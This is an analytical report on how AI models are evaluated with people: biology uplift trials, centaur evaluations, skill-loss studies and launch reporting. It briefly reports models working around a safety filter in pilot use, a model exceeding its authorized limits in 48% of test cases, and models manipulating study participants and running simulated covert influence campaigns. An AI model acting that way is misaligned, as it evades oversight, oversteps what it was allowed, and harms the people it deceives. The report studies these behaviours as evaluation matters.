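It is unclear whether Anthropic brought back the virology trial for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same general arrangement as before, in which the public version has strong biology safeguards and research organizations can apply for access to the other version.

### Criticism of the Mythos 5.1 judgment

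Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the judgment relies too much on slow, subjective tests with a handful of experts. In the chemistry ratings, for example, Anthropic reports that two experts found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 out of 4, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. With only three raters, the conclusion depends heavily on which experts the company invited.

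The reviewers wanted more experts, new automated tests and an independent assessment of the evidence that Anthropic keeps private. More experts and an independent assessment would clearly help, but the case for automated tests is less clear. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 mainly because the model had poor strategic judgment, lacked original ideas and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would notice, all of which are difficult to score automatically. Anthropic also plans to drop one of its existing automated tests because it doubts that a high score means the model's designs would work.

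Frequent releases make the problem worse. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and judged the new model partly by its similarity to the earlier one. An eight-week laboratory trial doesn't fit that schedule.

### OpenAI, Google and shared trials

OpenAI and Google appear to rely less on trials with people in this area, and neither seems to publish a biology uplift trial with each new model. OpenAI published an early trial in 2024, in which 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, answered written questions using either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. The gains from GPT-4 were small and not statistically significant. For its later model o3, OpenAI adapted a benchmark about laboratory procedures by replacing the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, a change that *STREAM (ChemBio)* discusses. Open-ended questions are closer to real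 use, but the model still answers them without a person. Hong and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's published results as an example of strong performance on tests of knowledge.

But both companies' models were in the two public trials, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, helped fund the laboratory trial. A shared trial makes sense when each participant is expensive, because one control group can serve several companies and the total number of participants can be much larger than the 6 to 12 people per group in Anthropic's virology trial.

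The shared trial had two disadvantages. Participants could switch freely between models, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them, and the trial finished too late to affect the models' release. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, when the companies already had newer models. A shared trial can show roughly how much benchmark scores overstate practical help, but it is too slow for a company deciding whether to release a model next month.

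### The STREAM reporting standard

Readers can judge these trials only if companies describe them properly. Researchers at GovAI, METR, SecureBio and elsewhere wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Co-author Luca Righetti also worked on the laboratory trial, and co-authors Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe worked on the computer study.

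The full checklist in the first version covers benchmarks, and an appendix gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people, but much of the checklist applies to both. A company should state in advance which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability. It should report which version of the model it tested, whether safeguards were on, what kind of people it recruited, how uncertain the results are, and any serious disagreement about what they mean. Where publishing a detail would be dangerous, the company should show it to an independent body that can vouch for it publicly.

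Anthropic's account of the virology trial meets this standard fairly well. It gives each group's size, the threshold for a notable result, the model version and the difference in time allowed. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, though, so a company could fully report a six-person trial and still learn little from it.

The advice about uncertainty and the standard's warning about control groups that use AI without permission matter most for trials as small as Anthropic's. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. In a control group of six, one such person could reduce the measured uplift by up to a sixth.

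## Centaur evaluations: proposals to make the human-AI pair the unit of measurement

In a centaur evaluation, a person and an AI system solve a task together under set rules. The name comes from chess, where a centaur is a player who uses a computer during the game. Laboratories already test people together with models in biology, and two groups of researchers have proposed doing the same for ordinary work. They hope this would lead developers to build models that help people instead of replacing them. In CentaurEval, a coding benchmark of this kind, programmers with AI did better than programmers or AI alone, but its designers had kept only tasks that AI alone nearly always failed. In a much larger body of experiments, pairs on average did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

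### Do benchmarks push developers towards automation?

Developers work to raise the scores that get attention. Most of those scores come from tests in which a model does a human task alone, so developers get better at building systems that work without people. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) conclude from this that researchers should increasingly use tests in which people take part. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, which a machine wins if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) had already criticized the resulting goal of matching human intelligence.

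The first step of the argument is easy to accept, since Meta would hardly have tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena if it didn't care about the ranking. The second step is that working to raise a model's own score produces a different model than working to raise its users' scores. But in HALIE and ChatBench, the stronger model was usually also the better assistant, so much of that work would be the same. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), which makes a similar case, cites research in which making an AI system more accurate could lower the team's results, because people struggled to predict what a very complex model would do. The two goals can evidently conflict, but it isn't clear how often.

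The last step, that new benchmarks would change what developers build, is a prediction. Companies that want to save on wages will pay for automation whatever the benchmarks measure.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson also argue that tests with people can be more challenging than existing ones. ChatBench gives some support for this. GPT-4o alone was nearly perfect in elementary mathematics, so a later model could hardly improve on it. People using GPT-4o scored lower, and a model that explained itself better or asked for missing numbers could still raise their scores.

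### Rules for the person, the interface and the score

The project page for the proposal, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists three things that the organizers of a centaur evaluation have to settle:

- **Participants:** who takes part and what training they may have. Organizers can recruit from a common pool of crowdworkers, let each entrant bring its own person, or use simulated users.
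- **Interface:** what the person and the model can see and do, and how they submit their work.
- **Scoring:** how to mark the result, and how much computing and human time the pair may use.

Organizers can also keep the interaction traces, to find out where pairs go wrong and to teach others what works.

The score depends heavily on who is paired with the model. An expert who has practised with the model for months gives a score close to the best that the model and a person can achieve together, while a crowdworker who has never used it gives the score a new user would get. A laboratory that enters its own expert can also win by finding a better expert, so a fair comparison of models would need to assign people to models at random.

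Organizers can open an existing benchmark to people instead of inventing new tasks, as ChatBench did with MMLU, although tasks written for pairs may be closer to real work. They can recruit participants through crowdwork sites, competitions, or products that already show different models to different customers. The Stanford page lists the lab's own centaur evaluations as still "being prepared".

### What one more minute of human time is worth

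The production function that Haupt and Brynjolfsson borrow from economics relates a firm's output to its capital and labor. For model i, their version is:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

The pair's result is Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget (for example, in tokens) and L is the number of minutes a person spends. People alone score f(0, L), and the model alone scores f(K, 0). The value of extra human time is ∂f/∂L, the change in the result per additional minute when the computing budget stays the same.

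Suppose people alone pass 45% of a set of tasks if they have ten minutes for each. Two invented models with the same computing budget give these pass rates:

| Human minutes per task | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 72% | 84% |
| 11 | 73% | 84.1% |
| 20 | 78% | 84.5% |
| 21 | 78.3% | 84.5% |

The eleventh minute adds 1 percentage point with model A and 0.1 points with model B. If a passed task is worth $200 and a minute of human time costs $1, the eleventh minute with model A brings in 0.01 × $200 = $2 and is worth paying for. The twenty-first brings in only $0.60, which is less than it costs. With model B, the first ten minutes cost $10 and bring in 0.04 × $200 = $8, so a company would do better to leave the person out. Ignoring computing costs, model B alone earns $160 per task, while model A earns $134 with ten minutes of human time and $136 with twenty.

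The example also shows a difficulty for the proposal, which is that ranking models by any one of these measures can give developers a bad incentive. At ten minutes, model B has the higher assisted score and the higher uplift (39 points against 27). A leaderboard based on either would favor the model that needs people less, and would encourage automation much as a static benchmark does. Synergy favors model A, by 12 points to 4, and so does the value of an extra minute. But a developer could improve both of those figures by making a model worse on its own. If model B scored 60% alone and still 84% with a person, its synergy would rise from 4 points to 24 without benefiting anyone. The Stanford page recommends reporting all of these quantities, which is more sensible than ranking models by any one of them.

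Measuring the value of a single minute directly would take about 31,000 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 72% and 73%. Comparing ten minutes with twenty would take about 800 attempts per group and would give an average of 0.6 points per minute over that range. In practice, researchers would have to test a few widely spaced time limits and estimate the curve between them.

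### Three tiers and more than one kind of result

Kulveit and colleagues want to keep testing models alone. A self-driving car, they note, has to be safe without help, even though it shares the road with human drivers. They propose three tiers:

1. Tests of the model alone, which are fast and cheap, screen for basic abilities.
2. Tests with simulated users help developers improve how a model works with people.
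3. Tests with real participants come last, for models close to release or to set a baseline in a new field.

They recommend simulated users only for screening, since these probably show too little of real people's biases, tiredness and variety.

Besides the finished work, they would measure how the collaboration affects the person and how smoothly the person and the model work together, including how they recover from misunderstandings. One of the more useful measures is whether people trust the model at the right times. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right, and two people each accept 80. One accepts exactly the right ones, while the other can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones and accepts 64 right and 16 wrong. Their acceptance rates are the same, so a test also has to record whether each decision was correct.

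Another measure is skill. Participants would solve problems without help before and after working with the model, to show whether they had learned anything.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a first benchmark use real problems from open-source software projects and include four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people who hand work to AI and return to it later. The last two conditions would help with a problem METR had, which is that developers now often do something else while an agent works. METR's experience also suggests that people would be least willing to join the group that works without AI.

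The proposal lets organizers weight the measures differently for different kinds of work. They might emphasize uninterrupted work for pair programming, and the share of errors the person catches for supervising an AI system. This flexibility makes sense, but a developer could favor whichever measures made its model look good unless somebody else fixed the weights in advance.

### CentaurEval's four conditions

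Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) built *CentaurEval*, a coding benchmark, to measure what people contribute to work with AI. They wrote 45 task templates for software engineering, machine learning and data science, at three levels of difficulty. To make the tasks hard for AI, they left requirements vague, put information in diagrams, or included old code with little documentation. To make them slow for people, they added repetitive work and unfamiliar programming tools.

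The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, with an hour for each task. A solution passed only if it met every hidden test, including tests of speed and memory use. The results below are for Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4:

| Condition | Passed | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
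| People alone | 17 of 90 | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| AI alone | 3 of 450 | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| AI, with a researcher fixing only procedural failures | 13 of 450 | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% |
| People with AI | 28 of 90 | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

Uplift and synergy are both about 12 points, because people alone did better than AI alone. The two wide intervals overlap, but the same people worked in both conditions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. In that comparison, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 100 experiments.

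The AI-alone score is low by design. Luo and colleagues accepted a template only if their baseline model solved at most one of 20 sample tasks and every other leading model solved at most one of 10. The pair's lead over AI alone is therefore almost no evidence of how the two compare on coding in general. Someone could make the opposite case by collecting tasks that AI always solves and people often get wrong.

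The comparison with people alone is more informative, because no similar filter guaranteed the size of the difference. But the designers had added work that is tedious by hand, so this comparison probably favors the pair too. The result shows that a programmer and an agent did better together than either did alone on some tasks in 2025, but not how common such tasks were.

Luo and colleagues describe the tasks as intractable for people or AI alone, which overstates the case, since people solved 37% of the easy ones unaided. AI helped mainly on harder work:

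| Difficulty | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Medium | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Hard | 2 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

AI alone also did better than its pass rate suggests. With procedural failures fixed, its solutions passed 30% of the individual tests on average, close to the 34% for people alone. Human-AI pairs passed 50%.

Participants took 47 minutes on average with AI and 53 without, but Luo and colleagues counted every failure as a full hour. Working backwards from these averages gives about 17 minutes with AI and 25 without for successful attempts. These estimates are almost the same for easy, medium and hard tasks, which is odd because harder tasks usually take longer.

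In the questionnaire, 51% of participants reported switching to a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI had become a partner in reasoning. At the least, it suggests that AI contributed some of the ideas as well as writing code.

The models date from mid-2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. If a current agent can solve many of the 450 tasks alone, those tasks would no longer require collaboration, though CentaurEval would still be useful for tracking how fast the need for people shrinks.

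*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the freelance marketplace Upwork, uses 322 real jobs that clients had paid for. Experienced freelancers divided each job into 5 to 20 requirements and marked work by AI agents alone and by agents with human help. *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index* (Rabinovich, 2025) reports that human help raised the rate of completed work by up to 70%. That figure is the best case, and it comes from a company that earns money when clients hire people. It also doesn't measure uplift, because it compares pairs with agents alone. A freelancer working without AI might have completed more than either.

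### When the model is better alone

CentaurEval's dependence on weak models points to a serious objection to centaur evaluations, which is that people can add little once a model does a task well alone. If the model is right 98% of the time, even a person with perfect judgment could add only 2 percentage points. Chess partly followed this pattern. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts Garry Kasparov's observation that the human in a centaur team at first handled strategy, but moved towards quality control as the programs grew stronger.

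The best evidence comes from two meta-analyses. In the first, from 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and both together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. Pairs beat people alone by 0.64, which puts the average assisted person at about the 74th percentile of people working without AI. But pairs fell short of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

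That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than AI alone, synergy was +0.46. Where AI was better, it was −0.54. An experiment that used the same set-up and equally accurate AI for different tasks illustrates the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

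Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If human and AI errors were independent, participants who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI would have been right 95% of the time in the bird task and about 88% in the review task. Participants came close in the bird task, but in the review task they were barely better than chance on their own and had little basis for choosing.

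Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots, but newer studies of generative AI had similar results. In their October 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, with limited human checks. From 420 papers, they obtained an uplift of 0.53 and a synergy of −0.35. The interval for synergy, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps the earlier one, so this isn't evidence that pairs are getting worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI alone and could be used to estimate synergy.

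Both estimates are probably a little too pessimistic. Synergy is judged against the better of two measured scores, which chance has often inflated, so the standard is slightly too high. The experiments also rarely divided the work between people and AI. Only three in the 2024 set did so, and more than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's output. The 2026 update found better synergy in experiments that divided the work, but this compares different studies and may reflect other differences between them.

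The objection is broadly right about output, since adding a person has usually worsened the result where AI is the better of the two. It is a weaker argument against testing pairs, because only such a test can reveal the loss. A company could then automate the task, change the interface or train its staff. The objection is more damaging to the hope that centaur evaluations would protect human jobs, since an accurate evaluation will often show that the task is better done without the person.

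### Would feedback help people use AI better?

People can't learn when to trust a model if nobody tells them when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included experiments in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Synergy differed as follows, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

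| Experiments | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who never finds out that it was wrong. With feedback, the same person could learn which explanations to distrust. However, the +0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No experiment in the set randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The earlier verdict may have been overly pessimistic, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's October 2026 press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, suggests, but these intervals don't establish that.

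Feedback also can't make a team better than a very good model if it only teaches people to follow that model. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful signals about its performance. Following it perfectly would only bring negative synergy up to zero. To get above zero, people have to know something that the AI doesn't, and recognize when they know it. An MIT study, which WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* summarized in November 2026, found that a very capable assistant can make a team worse if the person doesn't realize it is telling them something they already know. A radiologist might notice a shadow, see the AI point to it too, and wrongly count two separate signs of disease.

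An experiment with an answer key can easily give people feedback, but in much real work feedback comes late or never. A test that provides it may therefore show what people could achieve with training rather than what they achieve now.

### Better work now, weaker skills afterwards

A person may become less able to work alone even when the human-AI pair scores well. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with a total of 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. One group solved a series of problems with GPT-5, which already had the problems and solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The control group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems.

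With AI, people solved more problems and skipped fewer. On the last three, without AI, they did worse:

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but people in the AI group could pass that check with the AI's answers. The check removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak students in the AI group. The other two experiments used a test taken before the AI was available, so their 6-point and 13-point differences are more trustworthy. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily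 be due to chance.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers went on to solve 65% of problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have asked for hints. But the three groups had done about equally well on the first test, so motivation is less likely to be the whole explanation.

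The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants' pay didn't depend on their answers. The control group also got more practice, so part of the gap may be learning that the AI group missed rather than ability it lost. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, and it isn't known whether the gap would have lasted a day or would grow with months of use.

The AI raised people's output with it, f(K, L), during the session, but lowered their output without it, f(0, L), straight afterwards. A centaur evaluation that scores only the joint work would measure the gain but not the loss. The before-and-after test that Kulveit and colleagues propose could detect the loss, but only with a control group that never uses the model, since practice or tiredness alone can change people's scores.

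## What frontier laboratories report when they release a model

Frontier laboratories rarely report how well people work with a new model. Nearly all capability results at a launch come from tests in which the model works alone. People appear mostly in safety tests, where they attack the model or try to do something dangerous with its help. Laboratories also collect other evidence from people, through staff surveys, manipulation experiments, workplace trials and other studies, but they usually publish it separately and seldom repeat the studies for the next model. The main laws and reporting templates don't require them to do more.

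### Counting the capability results

The counts below include each named benchmark once. A benchmark is classed as involving people only if someone took part while the model was being tested. Writing the questions or the marking scheme does not count, since almost every benchmark would then involve people.

The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the direct predecessors of the current 5.2 models, lists 35 benchmarks. This total counts three versions of SWE-bench, a programming test, separately, and counts ProgramBench once, although Anthropic ran it both with one agent and with several. The tests range from repairing software to reading charts, answering health questions and designing proteins. All 35 appear to run without human participants. The list also omits tau-bench, a familiar test that uses a simulated customer.

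Some of these benchmarks involve people less than their names suggest. For HealthBench, 262 doctors helped write the marking criteria, but the patient's side of each conversation is fixed in advance. The model writes the next reply, and another model marks it. OpenAI built GDPval from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, and originally had professionals compare the model's work with another professional's. Anthropic's card uses GDPval-AA, a version designed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which a language model is the judge.

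OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays six benchmark results from the announcement:

| Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work in many steps) | Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost |
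| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Astra 9 points above GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost |
| Vals Science Index | New high for Astra |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal assignments) | New high for Astra |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | Sol within 0.5 points of Astra, at about a fifth of the cost |
| LifeVal | Sol above GPT-6 Astra, at about a seventh of the cost |

All six results compare one model with another, and none is an assisted score. The simulation in the Vals Science Index represents a biological system for the model to investigate, not a user.

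*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the model as Google's strongest, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and GPT-6 Astra (57). That index averages benchmark scores of models working alone.

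Google first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders and planned to gather their feedback before a wider release. The general release, which Kavukcuoglu announced on 10 November, came 13 days later. Feedback from specialists using a model in their own work could be valuable, but it doesn't measure uplift.

### What "a third of the cost" leaves out

OpenAI's cost comparisons are useful to anyone who runs a model without supervision, but someone who checks the results also has to account for the time that checking takes.

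Suppose a task costs $10 with an older model and $3 with a new one. A person whose time costs $60 an hour spends 20 minutes checking either model's result, which adds $20. The total falls from $30 to $23, a saving of 23%, although the model's price fell by 70%. If the new model's answers are harder to follow and checking takes 8 minutes longer, the total rises to $31, which is more than the total with the older model.

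This may be a real problem with GPT-6.2. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained of confusing responses, unproductive loops and work that stopped before it was finished, despite the strong benchmark results. OpenAI said some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the user experience could be better. The complaints are anecdotes and may describe an unfinished version. Measuring how long people took to get a usable result would have shown whether the problem was common and whether the last-minute changes fixed it.

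### Where people appear in a system card

The full card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives people a larger role than its capabilities chapter does:

| Part of the card | Who takes part | What Anthropic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Nobody | The model's scores on 35 benchmarks |
| Biological and chemical risks | Experts working with the model | The quality of their plans |
| Cybersecurity and agent safety | Outside testers | Whether attacks and attempts to get past safeguards succeed |
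| Influence campaigns | Simulated targets | How well the model runs a covert campaign |
| Pilot use | People using early versions | How often the model does something it shouldn't |

Only the biology and chemistry chapter has a heading for "human-run evaluations". Pilot use comes closest to ordinary work because the model does real tasks for real users. But Anthropic uses it to report the rate of bad behavior, such as working around a safety filter, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The same records could in principle show how often users got what they wanted.

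Anthropic also hires crowdworkers through outside platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and attack its models, which it describes as a way to improve them. These workers rate and red-team the models rather than use them for tasks of their own.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra compares models on difficult requests, some from real use and some from people who were deliberately trying to get a harmful answer. These requests are more realistic than invented ones, but once OpenAI has collected them, it can replay them to every new model without the people who wrote them.

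The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 again includes human-AI teams in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its results for two exercises with 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished in the allowed 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5.

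At eight hours per working day, 15 days is 120 hours, which would mean the model made the work 7.5 times faster. But nobody did the exercise without the model, so the participants and graders were guessing at what would have happened. METR's first trial showed that such guesses can be badly wrong. None of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may have helped people produce a detailed plan quickly without helping them produce one that would work.

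Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the higher biology threshold, but wants the company to specify what result would have crossed it. This is reasonable, because without a cutoff set in advance, one reader can find a rise from 8.4 days to 15 alarming and another can find it unremarkable.

### Claims that a model is better to work with

Anthropic's launch page for the 5.2 models reports that testers found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 communicated more clearly than earlier models of the same line. Beside the claim, Anthropic doesn't say how many testers there were, what they compared, or whether they knew which model they were reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, repeats the claim as part of Anthropic's "official pitch". He says the first customer testimonials are about problems the model solved and how well it understood what people wanted,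 and he notes that they still read as AI-written.

The published benchmark scores don't support the claim either, because none of them measures whether a person understood the answer. Chatbot Arena's votes might partly reflect the difference, but they also reflect accuracy, style and length.

Anthropic could run a basic test cheaply by showing 200 people one answer from the old model and one from the new, without naming the models, and asking which is clearer. If 60% chose the new model, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 67%, enough to support a claim of improvement. Anthropic already pays crowdworkers to choose between responses, so it may well have data of this kind. Because people can find a text clear and still misread it, a better test would check understanding, for example by asking readers which step of a plan the model had left unfinished.

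Anthropic's other examples on the page include a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and three working electronic devices. One example is about people working with the models, which Anthropic says helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This implies a very large uplift, since the engineers' unassisted score would be zero. The claim may be true, but it comes from selected successes, and "infeasible" presumably means too slow to be worth doing, which depends on how long the engineers thought the work would take by hand.

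OpenAI made a similar claim in September, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. It said the model was substantially better at understanding what users intended, so they could delegate work with more confidence. As part of its evidence, it cited a test of whether a model would go beyond what it was authorized to do when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

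That is a large improvement in obeying limits, but understanding intent also includes working out what a person wants from a vague or badly worded request. ChatBench's participants often left out information the model needed, and a test of authorized targets doesn't cover that. OpenAI also cautioned, in a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

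### Staff surveys of research speed

Laboratories have a safety reason to ask their own staff how much AI helps them. If models greatly speed up AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than expected.

Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They estimated that they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. Anthropic has also included smaller surveys in some system cards. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, 16 employees estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

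A range that wide probably reflects different ideas of productivity as well as different amounts of help. The respondents also work for the company that makes the model, and they may misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's study did. The surveys are better at showing a trend, if the same kind of staff answer the same questions each time. The September 2026 card has headings for a benchmark called CoBench and for general measures of research acceleration, but none for a staff survey.

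How fast individual people work also differs from how fast a laboratory moves. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 spent writing code and reading results and 50 spent waiting for training runs. If AI makes people twice as fast at writing code and reading results, the project takes 75 days, so the laboratory moves only 1.33 times as fast.

Anthropic's risk assessments focus on the pace of the whole organization. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic stated that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated the acceleration in November at about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3 times. METR had access to internal data on how quickly the models were improving, which is stronger evidence than people's impressions of their own speed. But it didn't compare researchers with and without AI, so the estimate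 of how much of the acceleration came from AI is a judgment. More computing power or better ideas could also explain part of it.

### Manipulation: real participants and simulated targets

To test whether a model can manipulate people, Google DeepMind let it try and measured whether their beliefs and behavior changed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments, in which 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India interacted with a model about public policy, finance or health.

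When the model was instructed to manipulate people in the experiments, it could change both. The results differed between topics and between countries, so a safe result on health in one country wouldn't guarantee a safe result on investments in another. The researchers also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, and found that this did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. This limits how far the test can be automated, because software can search a conversation for flattery or false urgency but can't tell from the text alone whether the other person was persuaded.

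These evaluations are interactive in the strict sense and are among the largest that any laboratory has published. However, they measure how well a model can manipulate people, not how well a person and a model perform together, so a model with a low score could still be a poor assistant.

Anthropic used simulated people in a related test, which measures how well a model plans and runs a covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared to have reached its ceiling.

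This was a sensible decision, given how much simulated customers differ from real ones in tau-bench. A simulated voter may be much easier or much harder to persuade than a person, and nobody can tell which without testing people. But Anthropic used a simulated operation again for Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and found that model slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 and more capable than Claude Opus 5. A simulation can support such a ranking if its errors affect all the models equally, but it can't by itself establish whether any of them crosses a threshold defined by harm to people.

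Google's safety reports also don't rely mainly on trials with participants. Google DeepMind publishes full evaluation results in these reports and summarizes them in model cards. For its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgment to identify chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios in which the model could give an attacker "meaningful uplift". It described the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain because data were lacking. An expert survey can identify which kinds of help would be dangerous, but an uplift trial is the direct way to find out whether the model provides that help.

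### Usage statistics and separate trials

Anthropic's Economic Index is the largest regular source of data on how people use one company's models. Its first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), analyzed more than four million conversations. Software matched each conversation to a task in the US government's database of occupations and classified how the person and the model divided the work. In 57% of cases, the person was learning, refining a draft with the model or asking it to check something, which the paper calls augmentation. In the other 43%, the person mostly handed the task over (automation).

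"Augmentation" here describes a style of conversation, not positive uplift as it does for Vaccaro and colleagues. An hour spent refining a bad draft with Claude counts towards the 57%, and a perfect translation from one request counts towards the 43%. The index has no control group, and nobody outside the conversation grades the finished work. Anthropic publishes it every few months, on a separate schedule from its model releases, and it shows how use changes across whatever models people had at the time.

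Laboratories have also taken part in studies that compare people with and without AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health, covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

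This study measured uplift in real work, and its result was much more encouraging than the Oxford trial's. The users were clinicians, and the tool read the patient notes directly, so it didn't depend on what patients chose to mention. It also interrupted only when it detected a problem. The study therefore evaluates the product and workflow as much as the model. A newer model with a better HealthBench score might reduce errors further, or it might produce more warnings that clinicians ignore.

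Anthropic has published a less favorable result about AI assistance. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the control group scored 67%. The AI group was slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The engineers couldn't use AI during the quiz, so it measured what they had learned, not the quality of their work with AI.

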